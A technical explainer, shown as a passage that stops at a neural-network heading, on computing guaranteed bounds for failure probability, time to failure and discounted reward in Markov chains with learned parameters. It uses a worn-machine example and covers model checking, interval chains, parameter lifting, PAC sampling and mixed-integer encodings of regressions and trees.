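# Bounding failure probability, time to failure and discounted reward in Markov chains with learned parameters

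## What is computed when every probability is known

A Markov chain models something that moves at random among a finite set of states, one step at a time, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. Engineers use Markov chains to model machines that wear out and break, computer scientists use them to model communication protocols and unreliable hardware, and health economists use them to track changes in patients' health and add up the cost of care. The usual questions are how likely the chain is to end in some bad state, how long it takes to stop, and how much reward or cost builds up on the way.

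Analysts traditionally entered the probabilities as fixed numbers, but machine-learning models increasingly supply them. For example, a regression fitted to hospital records can predict a patient's yearly risk of death from age and sex, so the chain varies between patients. *Formal Verification of Markov Processes with Learned Parameters* (Maaz and Chan, 2025) presents a method for finding the largest and smallest values that a failure probability, a lifetime or a cost can take over a set of such inputs, with a proof that no input in the set gives a value outside that range. The method builds on the older, simpler case in which every number in the chain is fixed.

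### The chain and a machine that wears out

A chain with n states has a transition matrix P, an n-by-n table whose entry in row i and column j is the probability of moving from state i to state j in one step. Every row sums to 1. A state is absorbing if the chain can never leave it. LibreTexts' textbook chapter *Absorbing Markov Chains* calls a chain absorbing if it has at least one absorbing state and every other state can reach one, perhaps after several steps. Those other states are transient, meaning the chain eventually leaves them for good.

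An example is a machine with four states: Working, Worn, Retired and Failed. The last two are absorbing. In each step, a Working machine becomes Worn with probability a, becomes Retired with probability 0.1, and otherwise stays Working. A Worn machine becomes Failed with probability b, becomes Retired with probability 0.2, and otherwise stays Worn.

| From | to Working | to Worn | to Retired | to Failed |
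|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 0.9 − a | a | 0.1 | 0 |
| Worn | 0 | 0.8 − b | 0.2 | b |
| Retired | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Failed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A learned model takes the machine's load x, a number from 0 to 1, and returns a = 0.1 + 0.3x and b = 0.3 − 0.2x. In Maaz and Chan's terms, x is the feature vector (here with a single entry), a and b are the learned parameters θ, and the set of loads over which an answer must hold is the feature set X. A real model would be a trained regression, decision tree or neural network. Two straight lines keep the arithmetic short, but they already cause some difficulty because a rises with load while b falls.

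For now, we fix the load at x = 0.5, so a = 0.25, b = 0.2 and every entry of P is a number. The calculations mainly use two blocks of P, called Q and R. Q contains the transition probabilities among the transient states, with rows (0.65, 0.25) for Working and (0, 0.6) for Worn. R contains the probabilities of moving in one step from the transient states into the target, which is the set of states whose probability of being reached we want to compute. If the target is Failed, R is a single column with 0 for Working and 0.2 for Worn.

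### Three quantities and their equations

The reachability probability is the probability that the chain ever enters the target. Let v be the value vector, with one entry for each transient starting state. A Worn machine fails in the next step with probability 0.2. With probability 0.6 it is still Worn, and its prospects are what they were. With probability 0.2 it retires and never fails. So v(Worn) = 0.6·v(Worn) + 0.2, which gives 0.5. For a Working machine v(Working) = 0.65·v(Working) + 0.25·0.5, which gives 0.125/0.35, or about 0.357. In general

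v = Qv + R1,

where 1 stands for a column of ones, so that R1 lists the chance of entering the target in a single step from each transient state.

The probability of reaching the target can be less than 1 because Retired is an absorbing state outside the target. If every state outside the target were transient, the chain would be certain to reach the target. The definition that Maaz and Chan use requires only that the transient states lie outside the target, so it allows a state like Retired, which is neither transient nor in the target.

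Adding up the probabilities of individual paths gives the same figure. Katoen's *Model Checking Meets Probability* uses both methods on a scheme by Knuth and Yao that simulates a six-sided die with a fair coin. The chain can loop between two of its states any number of times before it reaches an outcome, and each loop has probability 1/4. The probabilities of the paths to "four" therefore form a geometric series, 1/8 times the sum of the powers of 1/4, which totals 1/6. Solving the equations also gives 1/6 and doesn't require identifying the loops.

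Next comes the expected time to failure, or more exactly the hitting time: the expected number of steps until the chain enters the target. Every step from a transient state costs 1, so

v = Qv + 1.

A machine that retires never fails, so the expected time until Failed is infinite from either starting state. The sensible target is therefore Retired and Failed together, which makes v the expected time the machine stays in service. This is 1/0.4 = 2.5 steps from Worn and (1 + 0.25·2.5)/0.35 ≈ 4.64 steps from Working.

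Discounted reward is the expected sum of all future rewards, where a reward t steps ahead counts for only λ to the power t of its face value and λ lies strictly between 0 and 1. It covers the whole of P, absorbing states included:

v = λPv + r,

with r the reward for spending a step in each state. Let the machine earn 1 per step while Working, 0.5 while Worn and nothing afterwards, and let λ = 0.9. Retired and Failed then have value 0. Worn has value 0.5/(1 − 0.54), about 1.087, and Working has (1 + 0.9·0.25·1.087)/(1 − 0.585), about 3.00. Without the discount the same machine would earn 3.75.

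All three systems set v equal to a matrix times v plus a known column vector. Maaz and Chan use this shared form to develop their method for discounted reward and adapt it to the other two with small changes. If the starting state is random, the final figure is the average of v, weighted by the probability of starting in each state.

### Why there is one answer

A linear system can have no solution, one, or infinitely many, so a guarantee about v is useful only if the equations determine v uniquely. For discounted reward, they always do. If two vectors solved the system, their difference d would satisfy d = λPd. Each entry of Pd is an average of entries of d, so the largest absolute value in d would be at most λ times itself. Since λ is below 1, d must be zero.

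The equations for reachability and hitting time have no discount, but their solution is still unique if the chain leaves the transient states with probability 1. The difference d of two solutions satisfies d = Qd, hence d = Qⁿd for every n. The entries of Qⁿ are the probabilities of still being in each transient state after n steps. These shrink to zero as n grows, so d = 0.

The LibreTexts chapter proves that they shrink in any absorbing chain. Each transient state can reach some absorbing state in some number of steps, so the probability of not being absorbed within that many steps is below 1. Let m be the largest of these step counts and p the largest of these probabilities. The probability that the chain has not been absorbed is at most p after m steps and at most p² after 2m steps, and this bound tends to 0 as the number of steps grows. For the machine, m is 1 and p is 0.9, because a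 Working machine retires with probability 0.1 in every step and a Worn one leaves service with a higher probability.

The same fact means that I − Q, where I is the identity matrix, has an inverse equal to I + Q + Q² + …, which the textbook calls the fundamental matrix. Its entries are expected numbers of visits. Starting from Working, the machine spends on average 2.857 steps in Working and 1.786 steps in Worn, which add up to the 4.64 steps of service. Multiplying the 1.786 steps in Worn by the failure risk of 0.2 per step gives the failure probability of 0.357.

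The equations have more than one solution if they include an unknown for a state that never reaches the target. The lecture notes *Hitting times and Hitting Probabilities* give an example in which some states have no connection to the target, so any constant solves their part of the system. The true probability is the smallest solution with no negative entries. The same problem arises in the machine example if Retired has its own unknown, c. Its equation is then c = c, so every c solves the system, with v(Working) = 0.357 + 0.643c, and c = 1 wrongly makes failure certain. Katoen's recipe avoids this by finding the states that cannot reach the target and setting their values to 0 before solving the equations.

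Maaz and Chan impose a simpler and stricter condition for reachability and hitting time: each row of Q must sum to less than 1, so that every transient state can leave the transient set in a single step. This is sufficient but not necessary. In the textbook's example, a drunkard walks along a street with home at one end and a bar at the other, and he cannot reach either in one step from the middle corner. That corner's row sums to exactly 1, but he is still absorbed with certainty, after 4 steps on average. The machine meets the stricter condition at any load, since its Working row in Q always sums to 0.9.

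### What PRISM and Storm return

Exact model checking, in the sense used here, means computing such a quantity for a chain whose numbers are all fixed. Programs that do it go by the name of probabilistic model checkers. The user supplies a model and a property, and Hensel, Junges and colleagues (2020), in *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm*, describe three possible outcomes: the property holds, it fails, or the computer runs out of time or memory. The user can also request the number itself. In the language of PRISM, another widely used checker, the machine at load 0.5 takes a few lines:

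```
dtmc
module machine
  s : [0..3] init 0; // 0 Working, 1 Worn, 2 Retired, 3 Failed
  [] s=0 -> 0.65:(s'=0) + 0.25:(s'=1) + 0.1:(s'=2);
  [] s=1 -> 0.6:(s'=1) + 0.2:(s'=2) + 0.2:(s'=3);
  [] s>1 -> true;
endmodule
rewards "steps"  true : 1; endrewards
rewards "output" s=0 : 1; s=1 : 0.5; endrewards
```

The query `P=? [ F s=3 ]` computes the probability of eventually reaching Failed, `R{"steps"}=? [ F s>1 ]` the expected time in service, and `R{"output"}=? [ C{discount=0.9} ]` the discounted reward. Changing the target in the second query to `s=3` makes the result infinite, because PRISM defines the expected reward as infinite whenever the chain reaches the target with probability below 1.

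The program solves the linear systems above. Gaussian elimination takes time that grows with the cube of the number of transient states, so model checkers iterate instead for large chains. They start from v = 0, repeatedly replace v with Qv + R1, and stop when v barely changes. By default, PRISM stops when the relative change drops below one in a million, and reports an error if that hasn't happened after 10,000 iterations.

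The stopping rule is a weak point. Picture a single transient state that fails with probability 0.0000004 per step, retires with the same probability and otherwise stays put. Its failure probability is 0.5. Iteration from zero moves the estimate by 0.0000004 in the first round, and a rule that halts once the absolute change is under a millionth halts right there, with an answer that is wrong by almost the whole 0.5. This was no mere curiosity. Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes*, recount that until about a decade ago the standard iteration in popular checkers gave only lower bounds and had no sound rule for stopping. (Markov decision processes are Markov chains with choices added.)

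The fix is to run a second iteration down from an upper bound and stop when the two agree to within the required accuracy. PRISM and Storm both offer this method, called interval iteration. For the machine, if one iteration starts from all zeros and the other from all ones, the gap between them after n rounds is the probability that the machine is still in service after n steps, which is about 0.05 after ten rounds and about 0.00001 after thirty.

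Rounding is the other source of error. Even the probability 1/10 has no exact representation in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, and Hensel and colleagues warn that such errors can accumulate into incorrect results. Both tools can work with exact fractions, which gives 5/14 for the machine's failure probability and 65/14 for its expected time in service. Exact arithmetic is slower because fractions grow very long under repeated multiplication. Storm therefore either uses elimination or computes an approximate solution, finds a nearby fraction and checks whether that fraction solves the equations. PRISM's exact engine is suitable only for relatively small models.

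All of these calculations assume that the transition probabilities are known. Brázdil and colleagues call this assumption common and valid for formally defined protocols, but much less comfortable for real systems whose dynamics people can only approximate.

### From one load to all of them

Suppose now that the load is not 0.5 but could be anything from 0 to 1, so that X is the whole interval. For any single load the method above still works. Five of them give the following, each time starting from Working:

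| Load x | a | b | Failure probability | Expected steps in service | Discounted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.300 | 6.00 | 3.86 |
| 0.25 | 0.175 | 0.25 | 0.354 | 5.05 | 3.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.357 | 4.64 | 3.00 |
| 0.75 | 0.325 | 0.15 | 0.328 | 4.54 | 2.80 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.267 | 4.67 | 2.70 |

The failure probability is higher at intermediate loads than at either extreme. It is the probability that the machine wears out before it retires, a/(a + 0.1), times the probability that a Worn machine fails before it retires, b/(b + 0.2). As the load rises from 0 to 1, the first factor rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and the second falls from 0.6 to 0.333. Checking only the extreme loads would therefore miss the worst case. The five loads in the table also miss it, since the failure probability at x = 0.4 is 0.360, slightly above the table's highest value. Among these five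 loads, the time in service is longest at zero and shortest at 0.75, so the worst load for one quantity need not be the worst for another.

A finer grid would come closer, and with one feature it takes little computation. With ten or twenty features a grid is impractical, and a grid of any size leaves the values between its points unchecked. Simulation has the same limitation. Maaz and Chan observe that health economists mostly analyse chains of this kind by simulating patients, which lets them compare, say, men over 60 with everyone else but gives no formal guarantee about either group.

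For a single input the answer is one number, but for a set X of inputs it is a maximum and a minimum, each with a witness, meaning an input in X at which the chain attains it. Anyone can check a witness by putting it into the learned model and solving the linear system once. It is harder to prove that no other input in X gives a higher maximum or a lower minimum. Often the practical question is only whether the value stays within a limit, as when a regulator wants to know whether the failure probability is below 0.01% for every machine of a certain type. The answer is then either a guarantee for the whole set or one input that breaks the limit. The set need not be a single interval, and Maaz and Chan give the example of patients who are either under 18 or over 65.

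The condition for uniqueness must also hold for every input in X. If the learned model assigned a Worn machine zero probability of failing or retiring at any one input, I − Q would have no inverse there and the expected time in service would be infinite.

When x can vary, the entries of Q and R are unknown as well as v, so v = Qv + R1 contains products of unknowns. Maaz and Chan search for the maximum by optimising over x, θ, the matrix and v together. Earlier work on uncertain chains mostly left out the learned model, and either let each probability range over an interval or wrote it as a formula in a few parameters.

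## Bounds from intervals, formulas and samples

Bounding a chain whose transition probabilities depend on x takes the least computation if we ignore x and use only the range of each probability, from its smallest to its largest value over X. For the machine, whose load lies between 0 and 1, a lies between 0.1 and 0.4 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. A Working machine therefore stays Working with probability between 0.5 and 0.8, and a Worn one stays Worn with probability between 0.5 and 0.7. The retirement probabilities remain 0.1 and 0.2.

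### Interval Markov chains

An interval Markov chain gives a lower and an upper limit for the probability of each transition. It represents the set of ordinary Markov chains whose transition matrices have entries within these limits and rows that sum to 1. Givan, Leach and Dean studied the version with choices, called bounded-parameter Markov decision processes, in 2000. Sen, Viswanathan and Agha wrote about model checking for Markov chains with uncertain probabilities in 2006.

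*Generalized Parameter Lifting* (Heck, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) defines the result as the smallest and largest reachability probabilities in that family. As in the equations for a fixed chain, each state's value is a weighted average of its successors' values, but the weights are now the allowed row that makes this average largest for the upper bound or smallest for the lower bound.

Finding that row takes one sort:

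1. Give every successor its lower limit.
2. Sort the successors by their current values.
3. Hand the probability still missing from the row to the successor with the highest value, up to its upper limit, then to the next highest, until the row sums to 1.
4. Compute the weighted average, do the same for every other state, and repeat with the new values until they settle.

No allowed row gives a higher average, because in any other row some probability could move from a lower-valued successor to a higher-valued one without lowering the average.

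In the Worn row the lower limits are 0.5 for staying Worn, 0.2 for Retired and 0.1 for Failed, which leaves 0.2 to hand out. Failed has value 1, so it takes all of it and reaches its upper limit of 0.3. In the Working row the lower limits are 0.5 for Working, 0.1 for Worn and 0.1 for Retired. The remaining 0.3 goes to Worn, since a Worn machine is closer to failure than a Working one. Starting from zero for both states, the values develop like this:

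| Round | Worn | Working |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.000 |
| 2 | 0.450 | 0.120 |
| 3 | 0.525 | 0.240 |
| 4 | 0.563 | 0.330 |
| 5 | 0.581 | 0.390 |
| limit | 0.600 | 0.480 |

After twenty rounds, the value for Working is within 0.00001 of its limit. This value approaches the limit from below, so a valid upper bound requires the second iteration, which starts from all ones and decreases, as for fixed chains.

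For the lower bound, the spare probability goes to the successors with the lowest values, which gives 1/3 for Worn and 0.167 for Working. The interval method therefore puts the machine's failure probability between 0.167 and 0.480.

The same method bounds the expected time in service, with 1 added at each step. For the upper bound, the spare probability goes to the successor with the most service life left, which is Working. The bounds are 3.60 and 6.67 steps, while the true range over all loads is 4.54 to 6.00.

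A row can be limited by relations between its entries as well as by ranges. For example, an engineer may know that a Worn machine is at least twice as likely to fail as to retire, without knowing either probability. *Robust Model Checking with Imprecise Markov Reward Models* (Termine, Antonucci and colleagues, 2021) allows each state any set of rows that finitely many linear constraints can describe. A small linear program for each state in each round replaces the sort, and the outer loop is unchanged. The paper extends the method to rewards that build up over time and tries it on the costs of geriatric hospital departments.

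### What independent rows lose

The upper bound of 0.480 requires a = 0.4 and b = 0.3 together, but the learned model returns a = 0.4 only at full load and b = 0.3 only at zero load. The interval chain allows the pair because its rows vary independently. Researchers call such a set of matrices rectangular, meaning that it is the product of one set per row. The upper bound is a third higher than the true maximum of 0.360, and the lower bound of 0.167 is well below the true minimum of 0.267.

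If the operator can change the load at any step, the worst case is full load until the machine is Worn and no load afterwards. The failure probability is then 0.480, so the interval bound is exact. The bound is too wide only if x stays the same for the whole run of the chain, as a patient's sex does.

Heck and colleagues give an example in which the loss determines whether a limit can be proved. A chain reaches its target along a single path with probability p(1 − p)q, where p lies between 0.3 and 0.6 and q between 0.6 and 0.7. The true maximum is 0.5 · 0.5 · 0.7 = 17.5%, so a limit of 20% holds. The interval chain cannot prove this because it gives each transition a separate range. It allows p to be 0.6 at one state while 1 − p is 0.7 at the next, which raises the bound to 0.6 · 0.7 · 0.7 = 29.4%. Similarly, the machine meets a limit of 0.40, but its interval chain cannot prove it.

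An interval bound still holds for every x in X, because each x produces a chain in the family. Computing it takes time polynomial in the size of the chain. The bound suffices when the limit is loose enough, such as 0.50 for the machine, or when the rows really are independent because each comes from a separate study.

This method first requires finding the range of each learned parameter over X, which is trivial for two straight lines but difficult for a neural network.

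### From a chain to a formula

In a parametric Markov chain, the transition probabilities are formulas, usually polynomials, in a few shared parameters, which keeps the dependence. For the machine, the obvious parameter is x, with a = 0.1 + 0.3x and b = 0.3 − 0.2x.

The classic way to solve such a chain, which goes back to a 2004 paper by Daws, is state elimination. It removes one state at a time and reroutes the traffic through it. Suppose state s goes and some state u could enter it. The probability of moving from u to each successor t of s then rises by

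P(u,s) · P(s,t) / (1 − P(s,s)).

The division accounts for the loop at s, by the same kind of geometric series as in the die example.

Eliminating Worn is the first step for the machine. It stays Worn with probability 0.8 − b, so the divisor is b + 0.2, and a Worn machine eventually fails with probability b/(b + 0.2). Working now leads directly to Failed with probability a · b/(b + 0.2). The loop at Working has probability 0.9 − a, so the divisor there is a + 0.1. The result is the same product of two factors as before, now written as a single fraction in x:

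h(x) = a/(a + 0.1) · b/(b + 0.2) = (3 + 7x − 6x²) / (10 + 11x − 6x²).

The formula holds for every load, so we can find the worst load with calculus. The slope of h is zero where 24x² + 84x − 37 = 0. The only solution between 0 and 1 is x ≈ 0.396, where h is 0.360. At the ends of the interval, h is 0.300 and 0.267. The failure probability therefore ranges from 0.267 to 0.360, which is below the limit of 0.40.

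Taken separately, h rises in a and in b, so the interval method found its extremes at the ends of both ranges. Checking the end points of X would be enough if h were also monotone in x (only rising or only falling), but the machine's two opposing factors prevent this. In other chains the value may be monotone, but Engelen, Pérez and Rao (2025) note in *Analyzing Value Functions of States in Parametric Markov Chains* that proving this is in general as hard as checking the chain against a limit. Quick tests can confirm monotonicity for some chains but fail to settle it for others.

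An exact formula introduces no approximation error, but it can be very large. Each elimination multiplies polynomials and puts fractions over a common denominator, so the degree grows with the number of states. Engelen and colleagues bound the degree by a constant times n·d, for n states and transition probabilities of degree at most d. A polynomial of degree 20 has at most 21 terms with one parameter, but it can have about 30 million with ten.

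The blow-up comes partly from writing the formula out as a sum of terms. Engelen and colleagues show that a circuit, which stores each intermediate result once and reuses it, stays polynomial in the size of the chain, and that the same holds for the slopes. A small circuit lets us evaluate h quickly at any given point, but a model checker can already do that by solving the linear system, and fast evaluation alone does not locate the maximum. Exact formulas are therefore the best available method for chains with very few parameters, but become impractical beyond that.

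### Parameter lifting

Intervals give loose bounds quickly, while exact formulas are large. Parameter lifting, which Quatmann and colleagues introduced in 2016, starts with the loose bound and tightens it only where necessary. It treats each occurrence of a shared parameter as independent, bounds the resulting chain over a region of parameter values, and compares the bound with the limit. If the bound passes, the limit holds for the whole region. Otherwise the method splits the region and repeats the procedure on each part. Smaller regions have narrower ranges, so the values assigned to the same parameter can differ less and the bound is tighter. The method also tests individual points, since a single one above the limit shows that the limit does not hold throughout the region.

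Five interval chains are enough to prove that the machine's failure probability is at most 0.40 at every load:

| Loads | Largest a | Largest b | Upper bound | Within 0.40? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.480 | no, split |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.429 | no, split |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.400 | yes, just |
| 0 to 0.25 | 0.175 | 0.3 | 0.382 | yes |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.397 | yes |

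Checking a limit closer to the true maximum takes more computation. Cutting the range of loads into ten equal pieces gives an upper bound of 0.375, and a hundred pieces give 0.362. The excess over 0.360 shrinks roughly in proportion to the width of the pieces. The number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of parameters, so ten per parameter means a million for six parameters, although good splitting rules avoid cuts that don't help. The procedure always finishes unless the limit exactly equals the true maximum, in which case it may never finish.

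The original form of parameter lifting turns the chain into a Markov decision process in which an adversary picks the lower or upper end of each parameter's range at each state. It requires transition probabilities to be monotone in the parameters, so that they reach their extremes at the ends of the ranges. Every point in the region must also define a valid chain, and no transition's probability may drop to zero anywhere in the region.

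Heck and colleagues use interval chains in place of the opponent, which removes all of these restrictions. However, transitions whose probability can be zero can make the solution non-unique again. In one of their examples, the probability of reaching the target is p for every p below 1 but zero at p = 1, where the chain gets caught in a loop. The interval equations for the minimum then have infinitely many solutions. To make the solution unique, Heck and colleagues merge any group of states that the chain might never leave into a single state and add a transition from it to a dead end.

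Rewriting the chain before splitting also reduces the number of splits. In the example with p(1 − p)q, two successive transitions depend on the same p. Replacing them with a single transition of probability p(1 − p), which ranges from 0.21 to 0.25, keeps the dependence inside one entry. The first interval chain then gives 0.25 · 0.7 = 17.5%, the true maximum. Without the rewriting, proving the 20% limit takes at least six interval chains.

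The full transformation, called big-step, also moves transitions with constant probabilities behind those with parameters so that more of them can merge. It never swaps the order of two different parameters along a path, because that can make the bound worse.

Heck and colleagues tested this in Storm on one processor core, with up to an hour for each problem. A gradient search first looked for the highest value in a region. Storm then had to prove that no value in the region exceeded the one found by more than a small margin. In the hardest runs, this margin was 0.00001.

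On a benchmark called nrp, the big-step version needed a single region and under two seconds with 100 parameters, while the version without big steps timed out with five. But on some regions of another benchmark, nand, the rewriting took more time than it saved. The comparison covers only problems that at least one version solved within the hour, so it doesn't show how often both fail.

On ordinary problems, the new method, which uses interval chains, took 1.46 times as long as the old one on average, but it is much faster when one state has many parameters. For a chain whose first state branches n ways, the old method needs 2ⁿ⁻¹ choices for its opponent. It took 126 seconds at n = 23 and exhausted 32 gigabytes of memory at n = 24, whereas the new method took under a second for every n up to 32.

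Parameters can also be restricted to 0 or 1. Analyzing a power-management model with 16 such parameters and two continuous ones took 0.62 seconds, compared with 699 seconds for checking all 65,536 combinations of the 0-or-1 parameters one by one.

Engelen and colleagues found that first merging states with provably equal values sometimes speeds up the method. *Verification of Parametric Markov Automata under Time-bounded Reachability* (van de Glind, Volk and Willemse, 2026) extends it to continuous-time models.

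Parameter lifting guarantees a bound for every point of the region, and more computation can bring that bound as close to the true value as the user wants. However, the method can lose the relationship between parameters that the learned model provides. The splitting above worked because x was the parameter and both probabilities were polynomials in x. Suppose instead that the engineer treats the learned parameters a and b as the parameters of the chain and lets them range over a box, 0.1 to 0.4 by 0.1 to 0.3. The box includes the point a = 0.4, b = 0.3, so the method correctly returns 0.480 however finely it splits, even though no load produces this point under the learned model.

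With a logistic regression, the probabilities are exponential expressions in x, and with a decision tree they jump from one constant to another. Neither is a polynomial, so parameter lifting suffices when the uncertain quantities are just a few shared numbers, such as the loss rate of a network link that a protocol uses repeatedly.

### Sampling inputs at random

Sampling works with the learned model because it only needs to run it. Each round draws a random input from X, computes the learned parameters for that input, and solves the resulting chain. Every value comes from an actual input, so sampling never uses a combination of parameters that no input produces. The open question is what the largest sampled value implies about inputs outside the sample.

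The scenario approach, a technique from robust optimisation, provides an answer. Chi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Approximation and DIRECT Optimization for Parametric Markov Models*, apply it to parametric chains. They choose an error rate ε and a significance level η, and draw at least

(2/ε) · (ln(1/η) + m)

inputs independently, where m is the number of quantities to fit. Then, with confidence 1 − η, a fresh random input violates the resulting bound with probability below ε. The name for such a guarantee is "probably approximately correct", or PAC: η covers "probably" and ε covers "approximately". For a plain upper bound Chi and colleagues set m to 2, so 200 inputs are enough for ε = η = 0.05. Neither the number of states nor the number of features appears in the formula. Confidence is cheap, as lowering η from 5% to one in ten billion raises the sample from 200 to about 1,000.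 Halving ε, on the other hand, doubles the sample.

In the simplest case, if the largest of 200 sampled values is below the values of the top 5% of inputs, then every draw missed that 5%. This has probability 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. It is therefore almost certain that at most 5% of inputs have a value above the sampled maximum, but this argument doesn't limit how far above it they can be.

Chi and colleagues illustrate the method with a cloud service that either repairs a failed request locally or moves it elsewhere. They vary two parameters and look for the highest probability of recovery. A sample of 200 gives a maximum of 0.856, while the exact formula gives 0.859, at a corner of the region. Both are below their limit of 0.9, but with a limit of 0.857 the same sample would have led to a false certificate.

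A smooth function is unlikely to have values much worse than those already found. The machine's failure probability is nearly flat around its peak, and the 5% of loads closest to the peak all give probabilities within about 0.0002 of the maximum. But learned models are often not smooth. Suppose the model is a decision tree with a leaf that covers loads from 0.70 to 0.71 and returns b = 0.8, perhaps because the training data contained only three machines in that range and all of them failed. At those loads the machine's failure probability is about 0.605.

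A sample of 200 uniform loads misses the leaf entirely with probability 0.99²⁰⁰, about 13%, in which case the sampled maximum is near 0.36. The PAC guarantee still holds, because the leaf makes up 1% of the loads and the guarantee excludes up to 5%. With twenty features, a leaf can easily cover less than a millionth of X, and finding it by chance would take millions of draws.

A guarantee for all but an ε share of inputs is therefore weaker than one for every input, because the worst input may well lie in the excluded share. Chi and colleagues make clear that the guarantee applies to an input drawn at random, whereas the worst input is defined by its extreme value.

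The share also depends on the distribution of the draws. A uniform sample of ages gives 95-year-olds as much weight as 50-year-olds, but 5% of the age range need not contain 5% of the patients. In *Robust Verification of Stochastic Systems*, Badings (2025) distinguishes uncertainty where only the set of possible parameter values is known, which calls for a worst-case bound, from uncertainty where the values follow a probability distribution, which suits a probabilistic guarantee. His sampling methods for the second case require no assumption about the form of that distribution.

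Chi and colleagues also use the samples to fit a simple polynomial to the chain's value over the whole region. A linear program chooses the coefficients that minimize the largest error, λ, on the sampled points, and the polynomial is within λ of the true value for all but an ε share of inputs. For the repair option in the cloud example, a straight-line fit to 280 samples had a λ of 0.090, and a quadratic fit to 400 samples had 0.034. A second random sample gave 0.098 and 0.038, because λ depends on which points are drawn.

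The fit is useful for finding bad inputs. The linear function is largest at the same corner as the true recovery probability, and one run of the model checker there gives 0.859, higher than at any of the random points.

Their 2026 study mainly tests another way of choosing inputs, a 1990s optimisation method called DIRECT, short for "dividing rectangles". DIRECT evaluates the centre of the region, cuts the region into thirds along its longest side and evaluates the new centres. It then keeps cutting the rectangles that are either large or have high values. The benchmarks were 2,997 problems from PRISM's collection, with parameters in place of fixed probabilities. With ten minutes and 15 gigabytes of memory per run, random sampling finished 1,979 problems, standard DIRECT 1,380 and its best variant 1,516.

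Random sampling and standard DIRECT both finished on 1,339 problems. DIRECT found a strictly more extreme value on 1,127 of them and sampling on 59, so on most of these problems the sample missed the most extreme value. The difference was usually small, averaging 0.0046 for probabilities. The study did not compute the true optima, so how far either method was from them is unknown.

Evaluating h at chosen points gives a guaranteed bound on its maximum if a limit on its steepness is also known. If h never changes by more than L per unit of x, then its value at any input exceeds its value at the nearest evaluated point by at most L times the distance between them. For the machine, L is 0.37, the slope at zero load. With a hundred evenly spaced loads, every load is within 0.005 of an evaluated one, so the maximum is at most 0.0019 above the largest value found. The method needs only ordinary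 model checking and a value for L.

Chi and colleagues point out that estimating L from the sampled values doesn't work, because the steepest stretch may lie between the samples. For chains whose probabilities are linear in the parameters, they instead propose using the number of states times the steepest slope of any single transition probability.

This formula fails for chains that stay in a state for many steps. For example, suppose a machine fails with probability p in each step, retires with probability 0.01 and otherwise continues. The chain has three states and transition slopes of at most 1, so the formula gives L = 3. But the machine's failure probability is p/(p + 0.01), whose slope at p = 0.01 is 25. A small change in a state's transition probabilities has a large effect when the chain visits that state many times, so any valid L must account for the expected number of visits.

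Without a valid L, sampling is enough to answer questions about proportions, such as whether at least 95% of a fleet meets its target, provided the samples follow the distribution of the fleet's actual loads. Sampling is also a good way to refute a limit, since a single input whose value exceeds the limit disproves it, however it was found.

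## Turning the learned model into constraints

Sampling evaluates the learned model one input at a time. A solver can search all of X at once if the optimisation problem includes the model as equations and inequalities linking x to the model's outputs. The search then covers only pairs of a and b that some load produces, which removes the main weakness of the interval method.

Maaz and Chan assume that mixed-integer linear constraints can describe both the model and the feature set. These are linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be 0 or 1. Mature solvers exist for such problems, and the 0/1 variables can express "if" and "or".

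### From features to the chain

The path has three steps. The feature vector x must lie in X. One or more learned functions read x, and their outputs together form the vector θ. Affine equations, meaning linear equations with a constant term, then turn θ into the initial distribution π, the transition matrix P and the reward vector r:

π = A₁θ + b₁, P = A₂θ + b₂, r = A₃θ + b₃,

where the matrices A and vectors b are fixed numbers and P stands for its entries written out in one long column. Every entry needs such an equation, even if it is only a constant, so that θ determines the whole chain. For the machine, θ is (a, b), and the Working row is 0.9 − a, a, 0.1 and 0.

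Maaz and Chan describe a common pattern in health models, in which a model predicts the probability of death, θ, and the remaining probability is split equally among the other states. With n states, each of the others has probability (1 − θ)/(n − 1), which is affine in θ.

Some common constructions give transition probabilities that aren't affine in the model outputs. Suppose one model predicts the yearly risk of death d and another predicts the probability p that a survivor's disease progresses. The transition probability for progression is then (1 − d)·p, which multiplies the two outputs. Converting a yearly risk into a monthly one takes a twelfth root, which isn't affine either. In such cases the modeller must either train a model that predicts the transition probability directly or give the solver an extra nonlinear constraint.

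### Linear models and trees

A linear regression is already a constraint. For the machine, it is the single equation a = 0.1 + 0.3x, and a regression on twenty features is still one equation, with twenty coefficients. Ridge and lasso regression differ from ordinary regression only in how they fit the coefficients, so they are encoded the same way.

A decision tree needs 0/1 variables because its output jumps. Suppose a tree of depth 2 replaces the straight line for a. It first asks whether the load is at most 0.5, then compares lower loads with 0.2 and higher ones with 0.8. Its four leaves return 0.12, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. With one 0/1 variable per leaf, the encoding is

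- δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + δ₄ = 1
- a = 0.12δ₁ + 0.2δ₂ + 0.3δ₃ + 0.4δ₄
- x ≤ 0.2δ₁ + 0.5δ₂ + 0.8δ₃ + δ₄
- x ≥ 0.2δ₂ + 0.5δ₃ + 0.8δ₄

The first line selects exactly one leaf. If that leaf is the third, the other lines reduce to a = 0.3 and 0.5 ≤ x ≤ 0.8. Each leaf has its own variable, however few inputs it covers, so the constraints include even narrow leaves that random samples can miss.

At a load of exactly 0.2, these constraints allow both the first leaf and the second, although the tree returns 0.12. Both are allowed because solvers accept "at least" constraints but not "more than" constraints. Gurobi, the commercial solver that Maaz and Chan use, has an open-source package for embedding trained models, gurobi-machinelearning. The package's documentation, *Mixed Integer Formulations*, describes an optional margin ε that changes the right-hand branch to x ≥ 0.2 + ε. This removes the ambiguity but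 excludes loads between 0.2 and 0.2 + ε from the problem, because no leaf covers them.

The default, ε = 0, is safer for a bound because it never excludes an input, though the solver may report a maximum that the tree doesn't quite attain. The choice rarely matters for whole-number features such as age in years, because training software usually places splits halfway between observed values, for instance at 64.5.

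A random forest averages many trees, so it needs one such block per tree. A hundred trees of depth 8 can have 25,600 leaves, each with its own 0/1 variable. Gurobi warns that just building the constraints for a large forest can take a long time.

### Neural networks

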